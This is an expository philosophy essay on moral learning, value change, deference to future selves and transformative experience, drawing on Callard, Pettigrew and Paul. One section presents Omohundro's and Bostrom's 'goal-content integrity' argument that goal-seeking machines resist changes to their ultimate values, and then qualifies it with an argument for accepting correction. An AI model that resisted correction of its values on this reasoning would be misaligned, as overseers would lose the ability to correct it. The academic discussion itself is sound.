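# Moral learning and new values: endorsing changes we cannot foresee

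## The puzzle of welcoming values you do not yet have

People's values change over their lives. A man who never cared for children has a daughter and finds that her happiness matters to him for her own sake. A student takes up Greek to fill a gap in her timetable and ends up loving the texts. Someone who has eaten meat for thirty years without questioning it comes to believe that she was wronging animals. Many people later describe such a change as learning, saying that they now see something they used to miss. Moral learning in this broad sense includes coming to care about anything, even things that have little to do with duties to others. Its study draws on the philosophy of practical reason, decision theory (the formal study of rational choice) and metaethics (the study of what value judgements are about). A question common to all three is whether a person can have good reason to welcome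 such a change before it happens, when she cannot yet say what she will come to care about or why.

The difficulty is a dilemma. If a person can already see why something new matters, she seems to value it already and to have no new value to acquire. If she cannot see why, she seems to have no reason to seek it, and if she comes to value it anyway, that will be luck or someone else's doing.

Agnes Callard (2018) sets out the dilemma in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, adapting an argument that Galen Strawson made against moral responsibility in 1994. If someone values an end, E, and comes to value M because it is the means to E, she has only worked out a consequence of valuing E. But if she hated M beforehand, discovering the link does not explain why she embraced M, since she could have given up E instead. If she embraced M because she cared about E more than she hated M, her old values again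 determined her choice. And if nothing in her old values determined it, she picked M on a whim, and she did not create the self that resulted.

Callard grants that working out the consequences of an old value can take years and change a person a great deal. But this leaves open how the person acquired the old value, E, and the same two options apply there. Repeating the question eventually leads back to a small child, who is too young to be the author of anything.

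Both halves of the dilemma depend on what "seeing why" means. The first half equates it with valuing, but Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, gives grounds for separating the two. Following Samuel Scheffler, she takes valuing to have four parts: a belief that the thing is good, an emotional sensitivity to it, a disposition to treat it as a source of reasons, and a sense that these responses are warranted. Callard believes that opera is valuable, while her mother values it. An expensive trip to Bayreuth would make sense for her mother, but Callard's friends would be baffled if Callard went. A person can therefore believe in a thing's worth and still lack most of what valuing it involves. This weakens the first half of the dilemma, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to acquire the other parts of valuing, because people believe in the worth of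 far more things than they could ever take up.

The second half of the dilemma assumes that a person's reasons must all be reachable by sound reasoning from her current desires, a view philosophers call internalism about reasons. Callard's *Proleptic Reasons* (2016) rejects internalism for cases of this kind, such as a student who sets out to appreciate classical music. Wolfson (2024), in *Eros, Interest, and Partiality*, finds Callard's new kind of reason baffling and contrasts it with the simpler idea of partly grasping an ordinary reason. They disagree about the remedy, but both views allow a person to see a value in part, while the dilemma in its plain form assumes that she sees it either fully or not at all.

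### What counts as a change in values

An ultimate value is something a person cares about for its own sake. A preference is a ranking of one option above another, usually based on both ultimate values and factual beliefs. A value change is a change in ultimate values. A person who stops eating a kind of mushroom after learning that it is poisonous has changed a preference but not an ultimate value. She wanted to live all along, and she would go back to eating it if the warning proved false.

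Information can also set off a value change without being a reason for it. Suppose a sociable woman reads a letter telling her that a friend has died, and she permanently loses her love of company. The letter caused the change, but it gives her no reason to conclude that company is not worth having. A value change counts as a moral discovery if it also improves someone's grasp of what matters, on whatever account of improvement is under discussion. It counts as value drift if it responds to no reason, experience or argument.

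In *1. Premise one*, Nora Ammann (2023) distinguishes three kinds of value change: replacement, development and refinement. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one on the same issue, as when Anna, who ate meat, changed her mind about the moral standing of animals and became a vegetarian. In development, a person gains a new value without losing an old one, as when Bob, who valued courage, came to value compassion as well. Ammann's example of refinement is Clara, who took honesty to mean not knowingly saying false things and later extended it to rule out deceptive behaviour that involves no literal falsehood. Ammann does not insist that the three kinds exclude each other or cover every case.

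Ammann also proposes two conditions for a genuine change in values. The change must show in how the person reasons and acts, and the person must have been able, in some relevant sense, to change differently. Clara might instead have drawn a new distinction about white lies, or between being honest gladly and being honest reluctantly. If only one path had been open, Ammann thinks the change would be better described as a latent value unfolding. The second condition is awkward for anyone who thinks that some values are correct, since a person who could not help following a good argument might still have changed her values by following it. How strict the condition is depends largely on the meaning of "relevant", which Ammann leaves to common sense.

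A sceptic can say that none of these people changed an ultimate value. On this view, Anna always cared about suffering and only learned that animals suffer. Ammann illustrates the sceptic's case with someone who wants a yellow box because she likes chocolates and believes it contains some, then stops wanting it when she learns that it is empty. Likewise, Garry, who worked at poetry until he loved it, may have found a new way to get the pleasure he had always wanted. Ammann answers that one can always invent a deeper fixed value to explain a change in a shallower one, so the explanation fits any change and can't be used to predict one. Knowing that Garry seeks pleasure, for example, doesn't help us predict whether he will take to jazz. Her answer shows that the sceptic's account is empty as a general theory, but the account could still be true of some people, and Anna may well be one of them.

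### How much a person can foresee, and what she makes of it

Sometimes a person knows which value they will acquire. Nick Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, mentions someone who decides to have a child and predicts that they will come to value the child for its own sake, though they may not even like children in general now. The first half of the dilemma does not hold in this case, because the prospective parent can name and even explain the future value without having it yet.

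More often a person knows only the general area in which they will come to value new things. Callard writes that at the end of college, when she was about to begin a doctorate in classics, she would have said something vague about a fulfilling life if asked what she hoped to get out of translating Greek and Latin. After translating thousands of pages, she came to feel, for example, grateful to the scribes who had copied the manuscripts and responsible for handing the texts on. She could have predicted that she would care about something in classics, but she could hardly have predicted this gratitude or sense of responsibility.

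Sometimes a person knows only that some change will come. Ammann argues that everyone is in this position, because no one starts life with a complete list of the situations they might meet. When new ones arise, people have to form a stance where they had none. New methods of contraception, for instance, changed attitudes to sex, marriage and the role of women. A person with this little foresight can't assess any particular future value beforehand, only the way her values are likely to change.

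A person may permit an expected change in her values without approving of it. In Callard's example, someone might take a job that will make her jaded and cynical because of the good she can do there, and count the cynicism as a drawback. Bostrom observes that people often seem happy to let their ultimate values drift, perhaps because they do not know precisely what those values are. A person may instead pursue the change, as Callard did with classics. Or she may defer to its result, letting the judgement of the person she expects to become count in what she thinks and does now. Callard believes that the people she calls aspirants both pursue and defer, because they look up to their later selves and take those selves' values as the standard for their present efforts. But a person can expect a change without deferring to it. A young radical who expects to grow conservative with age may regard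 that as a fact about ageing and give it no weight.

Prospective endorsement is approval of a change in one's own values before it happens, and retrospective endorsement is approval afterwards, based on the new values. Retrospective endorsement is easy, since a person who values something judges it from a point of view that already assumes its worth. Callard argues that people can endorse only what they already value, which makes prospective endorsement hard. For example, a feminist might recognise that, given her other commitments, she ought to care about a form of activism, and still not value it.

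### The argument for keeping the values one has

A person may lack reasons to welcome a new value, and there is also an argument that they have a standing reason to resist one. The best-known illustration comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and appears in *Preference stability*, a reference article on the forum LessWrong. Gandhi does not want people to be murdered, so he refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. He expects that if he took it he would murder people, and he now regards their deaths as bad.

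This reasoning applies to any change in values. Let U be the measure by which a person ranks outcomes today, and U′ the measure she would use after the change. Let a be the best act by U among those that will be open to her later, and a′ the best by U′. Then U(a) ≥ U(a′), because a has the highest U of all those acts. Judged by U, keeping her values is therefore never worse than changing them, and it is better whenever a′ is not also among the best acts by U.

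Omohundro (2008) gave an early version of the argument, applied to goal-seeking machines, and Bostrom calls the resulting motive goal-content integrity. It applies only to ultimate values, since any sensible agent revises its means as it learns. Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent may change its goals so that others will trust it, because others have preferences about its goals, because storing a goal takes more resources than the goal is worth, or because it has a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. In each case the agent approves the change because of a value it already holds, so the exceptions all fall under the first half of the dilemma.

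erratio, a contributor to LessWrong, describes a subtler pill, which would make murder seem acceptable and leave Gandhi's other values alone. He would refuse that too. But erratio then asks what might persuade him, and imagines that Gandhi alone is able to prevent a disaster by killing the person about to cause it. If preventing deaths is what he cares about, such a case counts in favour of the pill, so the argument gives him a strong reason to refuse and no absolute bar.

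Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) go further in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, denying that instrumental rationality, the skill of fitting means to ends, requires anyone to preserve her goals. Roughly, they argue that a person is at fault for neglecting the means to a goal while she has it, but not after she has dropped it. Gandhi's refusal still looks right, and a remark by one of the three in discussion of the paper may explain why. Someone who believes that an act is wrong may have a reason to avoid becoming a person who does it, while someone who merely has a goal may have no similar reason to keep it. If so, much of the example's force comes from the reader's belief that murder really is wrong, and it gives less support to preserving values in general.

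Even if the objection fails, the argument relies on a premise that the notation does not show, which is that U is complete and contains no wish to be corrected. Where U ranks nothing because the person has never considered the matter, the inequality does not settle whether to accept a new value. A value like Bob's compassion may fill that gap, though it will compete with his courage for his time. The wish to be corrected makes a larger difference. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* describes a person bent on revenge against the Capulet family, and a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations could persuade him to give it up. If revenge is all he cares about, the talk threatens him exactly as the pill threatens Gandhi, and he should refuse to have it. If he also wants to be right about revenge, he has a reason to listen, even knowing that he may lose his desire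 for it.

In the notation, let W be what he is trying to get right, and U his present best guess at it. The act a′ now depends on what he finds out, instead of being fixed in advance. Suppose he thinks it 60 per cent likely that one project is worth his life and 40 per cent likely that a rival project is, and that only one of them can be. If he commits to the first project now, he has a 60 per cent chance of being right. If his values would reliably change to follow the truth, waiting for that change would make him almost certain to be right. This holds only if the change is reliable, so a wish for correction gives Gandhi no reason to take the pill, which would affect him in the same way whether killing was good or bad. How to tell a talk from a pill in less obvious cases is a separate problem.

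It also matters what W could be, and philosophers disagree about what makes a value judgement correct. Realists hold that some things matter whatever anyone thinks of them, just as the earth was round when people believed it flat. On their view, a person can discover that she was wrong about what matters, but she can also be wrong when nothing in her attitudes indicates it. Subjectivists hold that whether a value judgement is correct depends on the attitudes of the person who makes it, either her current ones or those she would have with more knowledge, more time to weigh arguments and better self-understanding. For them, a correction brings her closer to what she would want on fuller consideration. Constructivists hold that there are right and wrong answers about value, but that these come from the standards a person takes on in reasoning about what to do and do not exist before any such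 reasoning. On Christine Korsgaard's account, for example, people step back from a role or an impulse and ask whether they can endorse it, so a correction is a change that a person's own reflection requires.

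## Whether to defer to the person you will become

A person who wants to get her values right has some reason to listen to her future self, who will have seen more of life and had longer to think. But her future self may have grown tired or fallen in with bad company. Philosophers first worked on this problem for beliefs, and much of the debate about values concerns how far their answer carries over.

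Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for beliefs in 1984. Let P₁(A) be how confident a person is now that a claim A is true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let P₂(A) be how confident she will be at some later time. Van Fraassen's reflection principle is

P₁(A | P₂(A) = x) = x

where the upright bar means "on the supposition that". Supposing that she will be 70 per cent confident tomorrow that it will rain on Saturday, she should be 70 per cent confident of it today. If she thinks it equally likely that she will be 60 or 70 per cent confident tomorrow, she should be 65 per cent confident today.

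The principle is sound when the later belief comes from learning. Suppose a woman is 30 per cent confident that she has an illness, and she will get a test result tomorrow. She gives a positive result a probability of 0.25. A positive result would raise her confidence to 0.9, and a negative result would lower it to 0.1. (These figures are consistent, since 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3.) If a nurse tells her that she will be 90 per cent confident by tomorrow evening, the woman can work out that the result is positive. She then has the same evidence as her later self, so she should have the same confidence. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, credits Ray Briggs with the general point that the principle follows from the laws of probability whenever a person is certain that she will revise her beliefs in this way.

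Deferring to your future beliefs is a mistake when something other than learning changes them. In *Desire Reflection*, a 2008 blog post, Schwarz imagines someone who knows that a blow to the head will make him believe tomorrow that the Earth is flat. He should not start believing it today. Pettigrew's example is a person who has just eaten magic mushrooms and knows from experience that in ten minutes he will feel sure he is floating in outer space. In both cases, the later belief gives no evidence about whether it is true.

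The principle also applies only to claims whose truth does not change in the meantime. A reader of the blog post gave the example of an athlete who runs the high hurdles today and the low hurdles tomorrow. Tomorrow she will rightly believe that the hurdles on the track are easy to clear, but today they are not. Schwarz accepted the correction. This restriction matters for values because an event such as having a child may create reasons that did not exist before.

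### From belief to desire

Schwarz writes the matching principle for desire as

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x

where D₁(A) measures how much a person now wants A to be true, and D₂(A) how much she will want it later. If she knows that tomorrow she will learn something that makes her desperate to travel to Hamilton next weekend, she should already want to go. She may have no idea what the news is. Perhaps a friend there is ill, or a band she loves is reuniting, but whatever it is, it already gives her a reason to go.

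He derives this principle from the one for belief. Suppose a person knows that she will later want A to degree x, as a rational response to new information. Some of the pieces of information she might receive would make A desirable to degree x, given what she cares about now. She knows that she will receive one of these, so she knows she will later be certain that one of them is true. By the reflection principle for belief, she should already be certain of that. Given that one of them is true, A is desirable to degree x, so she should already want A to that degree.

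The words "given what she cares about now" limit what this proves. The information changes her preference about A but not her ultimate values, so the proof covers the trip to Hamilton but not a change in values. To extend the proof, one has to treat an ultimate value as a kind of belief about how much something really matters, so that experience can count as evidence for or against it. Pettigrew calls people who take this view objectivists. His example is Blandine, who for years wanted to play in a band and now wants only to study particle physics. An objectivist would say she has become less confident that playing music is worth a great deal and more confident that studying physics is. If this describes value changes correctly, the reflection principle for desire applies to them, on the same conditions as before.

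### Mary's lottery ticket

The blog post replied to a paper by Frank Arntzenius, who relied on a different principle for desire, D₁(A) = E₁(D₂(A)). It sets a person's present desire equal to the average of the desires she might have later, weighted by their present probabilities. For beliefs, the averaging version follows from van Fraassen's principle, as in the rain example, but for desires it does not. Schwarz uses a lottery to show why.

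Mary can buy a ticket for $1 that gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning $1000. Without a ticket, she still has a 0.01 per cent chance because of an administrative error. Later, she forgets whether she bought a ticket and then learns whether she has won.

| | Buying a ticket | Not buying a ticket |
|---|---|---|
| Value to Mary beforehand | $499 | $0.10 |
| Value once she learns that she won | $999 | $1000 |
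| Value once she learns that she lost | −$1 | $0 |

Beforehand, she should obviously buy the ticket. Afterwards, whether she won or lost, she will hope she did not buy it, because it cost a dollar and can no longer affect the result.

Suppose Mary is fairly sure that she will buy a ticket. She then gives winning a probability of about 0.5, and the values she might later put on not having bought average about $500. She now values not having bought at 10 cents, so she violates the averaging principle by a wide margin. Yet she has made no mistake, and she satisfies the conditional principle. She will value not having bought at $1000 only if she wins, and winning without having bought a ticket would be worth $1000 to her today.

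The average goes wrong because it uses a 0.5 probability of winning, which is right only if Mary buys a ticket, even when she does not buy one. If she does not buy, the average should be 0.0001 × $1000 + 0.9999 × $0, or 10 cents, which is what not buying is worth to her now. So Mary can be right to act as she does even when she is certain that she will later wish she had acted otherwise. This is a reason to be cautious about the thought "I'll be glad I did it" as well.

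Pettigrew proves an averaging result for objectivists that avoids the error. The value a person now puts on an act equals the average of the values she might put on it later, weighted by their probabilities on the supposition that she performs it. The result also requires her beliefs, including those about what is valuable, to satisfy the reflection principle, so she must not expect them to drift in a known direction. Finally, supposing that she performs the act, her beliefs about how the world will turn out must be independent of her beliefs about what is worth having.

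He illustrates the result with Effie, who is 20 and deciding whether to join the army. She thinks a soldier's life is equally likely to be worth 9 or 1, so she values it at 5, the same as civilian life. She has noticed how people's values develop in their twenties, and she expects that by 30 she will be 90 per cent confident of one answer or the other, whichever career she chooses. She will then value enlisting at either 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.2 or 0.1 × 9 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.8. These average 5, the value she gives it now, so her certainty that her values will change a great deal gives her no reason to change them today.

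### Why a trusted change cannot have a known direction

Suppose a woman is about to make an honest study of a cause, such as the protection of wild rivers. She thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that she will value the cause at 10 afterwards and a 40 per cent chance that she will value it at 0. If she trusts the study, and if studying rivers does not alter how much they matter, she should value the cause now at 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. Her valuation then has a 60 per cent chance of rising by 4 and a 40 per cent chance of falling by 6, so the expected change is 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 6 = 0.

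The same holds for any process a person trusts as a way of learning. She may think a rise more likely than a fall, as here, but she can't be sure of one, and the possible falls must be larger so that the two balance. Suppose she values the cause at 3 today but expects the study to bring her to 6 on average. She could move to 6 at once, since her reasons for expecting the study to raise her value for rivers are already evidence for valuing them more. Or she could distrust the study, perhaps because campaigners run the course and everyone who takes it comes out an enthusiast, whatever the merits of the cause. She cannot consistently trust the study completely and stay at 3 unless, as with the hurdles, the facts are going to change.

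She can move to 6 without feeling like an enthusiast, just as Callard believed in the worth of opera without valuing it. She can still let the cause count for 6 when she decides how to spend her time or money.

The study can be worthwhile even though her expected change is zero. Suppose she can give her savings either to the rivers or to a hospice, which she values at 5 and expects to go on valuing at 5. Without the study she would choose the rivers, for an expected value of 6. After it, she would choose the rivers if she had come to value them at 10 and the hospice if she had come to value the rivers at 0. The expected value is then 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8. By her own present estimates the study adds 2, so she has good reason to welcome it without knowing which way it will change her. She prospectively endorses the process, and endorses either result only because it would come from that process.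 This calculation requires her to list the possible results, so she needs a different method for possibilities she cannot list.

### Later selves who are different but no wiser

Many real changes have a predictable direction. Derek Parfit's best-known example, from 1984, is a young Russian nobleman of the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as someone else.

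If the nobleman expects his ideals to fade, he must either give up some of his socialism now or distrust whatever he expects to erode it. He distrusts it, and rightly so if the cause is comfort and the company of other landowners. But managing an estate might also teach him something, for instance that peasants who receive land without tools or credit soon lose it to moneylenders. His wife's promise would then bind him to a plan he had good reason to drop. He might have done better to ask her to hold him to it unless he could name something he had learned.

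Pettigrew describes a similar but milder case. Fernando's pension scheme offers to donate a tenth of his pension to effective charities, and his choice is binding. He favours the offer now, but he knows that when he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Pettigrew thinks the natural reaction is that Fernando's opinions will change irrationally, so he should act on his current ones. But the change may not be irrational. A father may come to understand better what he owes his children, and it is easy to call any change irrational when one dislikes it in advance.

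Franklin's case is harder than Fernando's. Franklin can donate to a health charity or an education charity. He prefers health now, but he knows from watching his relatives that he will prefer education by the time he retires. He thinks both preferences are reasonable and expects to move from one to the other by reasonable steps. His later self will be no better or worse informed than he is now.

Pettigrew finds the same pattern in beliefs. The evidence about a possible stock market crash might permit any degree of confidence between 0.44 and 0.47, and someone might move from 0.45 to 0.46 over two hours without learning anything new. She does not have to start at 0.46 just because she will end there. Philosophers who think that a body of evidence always supports exactly one degree of confidence will reject this example. But the corresponding claim about values, that only one ranking of health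 and education is reasonable, is harder to believe.

An objectivist can answer that Franklin should treat his later opinion as evidence, as he would the opinion of a sensible friend. How far he should move depends on how reliable that opinion is. Pettigrew borrows an example from Titelbaum and Kopec in which ten people judge a series of hypotheses. Each time, nine reach the right answer and one dissents, and each person is the dissenter equally often. Someone in the room who judges a hypothesis true should be 90 per cent confident of it. Suppose she then asks one of the others at random and hears the opposite answer. Either she is the dissenter and was certain to hear disagreement (0.1 × 1), or she is in the majority and happened to ask the dissenter (0.9 × 1/9). These cases are equally likely, so her confidence should fall to 50 per cent. If she hears agreement instead, she can be certain.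 The arithmetic is the same if the other nine are her own future selves. So a later opinion that deserves respect may be a reason to compromise, or to be more confident than either self was alone.

This would answer the question of deference if a single correct scale of value existed, but Pettigrew doubts that one does. He accepts some objective facts about value, such as that the end of the world would be worse than a scratched finger. But the objectivist also needs facts about whether health matters more than education, whether a life among books is better than a life in nature, and by exactly how much. Pettigrew finds it extremely implausible that such facts exist. His objection still allows deference on some questions. If there is a fact about whether animal suffering matters, a person can defer to a better-informed later self about it, and she will need another method only where several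 answers are acceptable.

### Giving every self a weight

Where no answer is the correct one, a person might judge a change by the desires she has before it or by those she has after it. *The Desire Machine*, a paper about well-being, describes problems with both policies. Judged by her earlier desires, almost any change looks like a mistake, as the pill did to Gandhi, even outgrowing her childhood desires. If her later desires decide the matter, she should acquire whichever desires are easiest to satisfy, and the best treatment would be surgery that makes her want everything that actually happens. The paper imagines a patient who, after such surgery, is content with the world as it is, including its injustices, and sinks into lethargy. It proposes that a satisfied desire should count for more the more desirable its object is. This brings back a standard independent of the person's actual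 desires, though not necessarily the same standard for everyone.

Edna Ullmann-Margalit proposed something close to a third policy, on which a person consults her preferences about her own preferences. Someone who does not want children but wishes she did could adopt a child for that reason. Pettigrew objects that these higher preferences often change along with the lower ones, so she would still have to choose between her present and future preferences. He also sees no reason why the higher preference should always take priority. A man who watches reality television and wishes he preferred Handel could resolve the conflict by dropping the wish.

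His own proposal is to treat a person as a group whose members are her past, present and future selves. The present self decides for all of them. On matters of fact she can use her current beliefs, because every self wants the truth, and her beliefs already take account of what she knows about theirs. Values are different if they have no common target. Someone who makes a decision for a group purely by his own tastes, while merely noting that the others have different ones, treats them unfairly. Pettigrew thinks that a present self can be unfair to her other selves in the same way. So she should give each outcome a weighted average of the selves' ratings, and choose the act with the highest expected value by that average:

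V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) Σᵢ αₛᵢUₛᵢ

Here, s is a way her life might go, and P(s | a) is its probability on the supposition that she performs act a. Uₛᵢ is the rating that her self at time i would give to that life if she were living it, and αₛᵢ is the weight of that self. The weights for each life add up to 1.

A woman might now rate parenthood 2 and childlessness 8. If she has a child, she will come to rate parenthood 9. If she does not, she will come to rate childlessness 7. Leaving aside her past selves, we can score each life by averaging her present rating of it, with weight α, and the rating she would give it later if she lived it, with weight 1 − α. Parenthood then scores 2α + 9(1 − α) = 9 − 7α, and childlessness scores 8α + 7(1 − α) = 7 + α. Parenthood scores higher only if 9 − 7α > 7 + α, or α < 0.25. With equal weights, childlessness scores 7.5 and parenthood 5.5.

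Doubt about the forecast lowers the threshold. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that she will regret having the child and will rate parenthood at 3 instead of 9, the expected later rating falls to 7.8, and parenthood scores higher only if her present self has a weight below about 0.12.

Before she averages anything, though, she has to decide whether the change parenthood would bring counts as learning. If she would later rate parenthood 9 because she had learned how good it is to raise a child, then by the reflection principle she should rate it 9 today, and parenthood is the better choice whatever the weights are. The same forecasts therefore support different choices depending on her answer, which may matter more than the precise value of α.

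### Whether a later 9 means the same as a present 9

The calculation also assumes that the later mother's ratings are on the same scale as those of the woman deciding. Decision theorists usually measure how strongly a person values something by the risks she would take to get it. Her worst outcome gets 0 and her best gets 10. If she is indifferent between a third outcome for certain and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, the third outcome gets 7. This fixes how her own outcomes compare with one another, but the choice of 0 and 10 is arbitrary, like the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit, and so is the choice of scale for the later mother. If the later mother's 9 is equivalent to only 7 on the present scale, the average for parenthood becomes 7 − 5α. Parenthood then scores lower than the other life if the present self has any weight, and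 the two tie if it has none.

Pettigrew considers several ways of aligning the scales. One is to assume that everyone's worst outcome is equally bad and everyone's best outcome equally good. But then a man would raise the value of his lemon ice cream by imagining ever more horrible tortures. Another, which the economist John Harsanyi proposed for comparing different people, is to imagine being each of them and ask which position one would prefer. This works badly for the choices that trouble people most because, as L. A. Paul argues, a person often can't accurately imagine what it will be like to be her later self. A third is to look for outcomes whose value has not changed. But if a complete description of an outcome includes whether the person is a parent, and her feelings about parenthood have changed, every outcome has risen or fallen in value.

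His preferred method is to compare differences. Suppose the mother remembers rating one possible life 2 and another 5, and judges that her rating of the first has since risen by as much as the gap she used to see between them. Then its new rating is 5 on the old scale. Two such judgements, about lives she does not now value equally, are enough to fix the new scale. This seems easier than measuring the absolute strength of a desire by introspection, and people do say things like "I care about my work half as much as I used to." But the mother can make the comparison only after the child has arrived, and she must then rely on her memory of how she used to feel. When she is deciding whether to have the child, she must either guess the result or ask other mothers, and asking them brings back the problem of comparing different people's scales.

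### What fixes the weights

Even if the values of different selves can be measured on a common scale, the formula does not determine how much weight each self should get. Pettigrew finds few constraints on the weights, and those he finds are closer to moral duties than to requirements of rationality. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a short restatement of his view, he argues that a person must give some weight to her future selves, because her decision affects them. She must also give some weight to her past selves if they made sacrifices that put her where she is, though neither duty determines how much.

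The claim about past selves is controversial. Richard Brandt thought it strange to base a decision partly on what one wanted ten years ago. Others have objected with the example of a lifelong atheist who, terrified on his deathbed, wants to call a priest. If past values don't count, he should call one, and many people find that hard to accept. Pettigrew agrees that past values can count but rejects the example. He suspects that the man still has his old values and that fear is tempting him to act against them. If so, some apparent changes in values are not real changes, and a person need not give weight to a later self who is merely giving in to temptation.

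To help set how much weight each self gets, Pettigrew uses another of Parfit's ideas, that how closely two selves are connected often matters more than whether they belong to the same person. Selves can be close because they share memories and beliefs, because one has made sacrifices for the other, or because they have similar values. Pettigrew does not require equal weights for all selves, since a person who had to weigh them equally might feel alienated from her own decisions.

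Similarity of values is an awkward basis for weights in these cases, because the more a change would alter someone, the less her later self would count. The rule therefore favours the values she already has. In the example, parenthood comes out ahead only if the woman gives the mother she would become more than three times the weight she gives her present self, and similarity gives her no reason to do that if the mother's values are very different from her own.

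But a long life favors parenthood if later years carry enough weight. Suppose she has forty years to live, and her values change within a year and then stay the same. If every year has equal weight, the present year has 1/40 of the total, or 0.025, and parenthood wins easily. If each year has half the weight of the one before, the present year has about 0.5 of the total and childlessness wins. In general, if each year has r times the weight of the one before, the present year's share of a long life is roughly 1 − r. Parenthood then wins only if r is above about 0.75, meaning that weight falls by less than about a quarter each year.

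Two women with the same ratings and forecasts could therefore choose differently without either making a mistake. Weighting can make it rational to choose a life one does not now want, but it does not show that one ought to want that life already. The reflection principle does show this when the change comes from learning.

The method also requires a great deal of foresight. Pettigrew accepts that his average may rank the same two acts differently depending on how finely a person describes the outcomes. To prevent this, he requires the descriptions to include everything that any of the person's past, present or possible future selves cares about. The woman can include whatever she expects to matter to a mother, but not things that wouldn't occur to her until she had a child.

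## Choosing when you cannot list the possibilities

To average over her selves, a person needs a rating for every way her life might go. Paul (2015) argues in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* that people cannot form such ratings for some of their largest choices. Her example is a childless couple deciding whether to have a child. They follow the usual advice, which is to picture life with a child, compare it with life without one, and choose whichever seems better for them. Paul argues that a choice made this way is not rational, whichever option they take.

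Paul's argument builds on Frank Jackson's thought experiment about a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. The scientist knows every scientific fact about colour, but she learns what it is like to see red only when she goes outside. Until then, Paul says, she cannot know whether seeing red will delight or terrify her, or how strongly. Even if someone assured her that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at the sight of red was like. So she cannot say what the experience would be worth to her.

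Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. An experience is personally transformative if it changes the person deeply, for instance by replacing their core preferences. A first taste of Vegemite, the Australian spread, is epistemically transformative but rarely changes anyone's life. According to Paul, having a first child is usually transformative in both ways. She points to the strain of pregnancy and birth, the hormonal changes in both parents, and the first sight and touch of the baby.

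Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out the argument in steps that fit any experience of this kind:

1. Some choices may lead a person to an epistemically transformative experience.
2. She does not know beforehand what such an experience would be like.
3. If she does not know what it would be like, she cannot rationally judge how good or bad it would be for her.
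4. If she cannot judge that, she cannot rationally choose between options when one of them would lead to the experience.
5. So there are choices, including whether to have a child, that she cannot make rationally.

To use decision theory, a person must assign a value to each possible outcome. Paul would accept rough values, but she thinks prospective parents cannot estimate even those. They are like someone asked how much he would value winning a lottery without knowing the prize. A prospective parent may guess a value that turns out to be right, but Paul does not count a lucky guess as rational, because the parent had no evidence for it.

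The change in what they want adds to the difficulty, since they cannot yet predict the new preferences they would have to weigh against their present ones. (Ruth Chang adds that the making of a choice can itself change a person, before any experience follows.)

Paul considers several ways around the problem. One is to use a rule that doesn't need probabilities, such as maximin, which picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. A diner in an unfamiliar restaurant can use it to order the plain steak, because she has eaten decent steak, good fish and bad fish before and can compare them. But a visitor to Australia who has never tasted anything like Vegemite can't use the rule, because she can list "Vegemite tastes disgusting" as an outcome without knowing how disgusting it would be. The couple could also set aside what parenthood is like and decide on other grounds, such as wanting an heir.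 Paul replies that the experience might be so good or so bad that these other considerations hardly matter.

Prospective parents could also rely on surveys. Paul describes the research as mixed, but says much of it found that parents with children at home were, on average, less satisfied with their lives. She imagines Sally, who has always thought a child would make her happy but stays childless purely because of such findings. Paul finds this way of deciding bizarre. She concludes that prospective parents must either ignore their own feelings about having a child or fail to choose rationally.

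### Choosing in order to find out

In her 2014 book *Transformative Experience*, Paul suggests choosing for the sake of revelation. The couple should ask whether they want to discover what life as parents is like and who they would become, however it turns out. They can answer this using preferences they already have.

Villiger (2024), in a survey of the debate also titled *Transformative Experience*, reports that the proposal won little support. If the value of discovery lies in how it feels to discover something, the couple know as little about it as about the rest of the experience. If its value lies elsewhere, for example in having a wider range of experience, it is one more consideration like wanting an heir, and Paul has argued that the unknown experience might outweigh those. The proposal also doesn't help someone choose between two unfamiliar lives, say as a monk or as a soldier,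 since he would discover something either way.

Wanting to find out may also be a poor reason for doing something that deeply affects another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* raises this problem for marrying or having a child, and adds that Paul could call it a moral objection that applies equally to choosing out of self-interest. Bykvist (2019), in *Paul's Reconfiguration of Decision-Problems in the Light of Transformative Experiences*, finds some truth in her approach for trying a new taste safely, with nothing important at stake, but finds it less convincing for parenthood. One difference is how bad the result could be. A year of solitary confinement would reveal a great deal, but hardly anyone would choose it for that reason. People who do something to find out what it is like have usually already judged that the result will be bearable, which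 requires the kind of estimate Paul thinks they cannot make.

### Estimating the value of an experience you have not had

Dougherty and colleagues reject step 3 of the argument. They argue that a person can have evidence about how much an experience is worth without knowing what it is like. In their example, a funfair has a Mystery Closet, which gives visitors an experience that almost none of them has had before. Entry is free, and thousands of people have gone in and all say they greatly valued it. Someone who has no idea what happens inside still has good reason to go in. Likewise, people who don't know what torture is like can rationally turn down a couple of dollars to undergo it.

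A newcomer can also use divided opinions. If half the people who try durian, a strong-smelling fruit, quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating, she can give each reaction a probability of 0.5. She can learn from other people's behaviour too, just as anyone can see that a dog racing along a beach is enjoying itself without knowing what it is like to be a dog. She can reason from similar experiences as well. Someone who hates soy sauce and anchovies will probably hate Vegemite, and a childless teacher who loves looking after small children knows something about how he would find parenthood.

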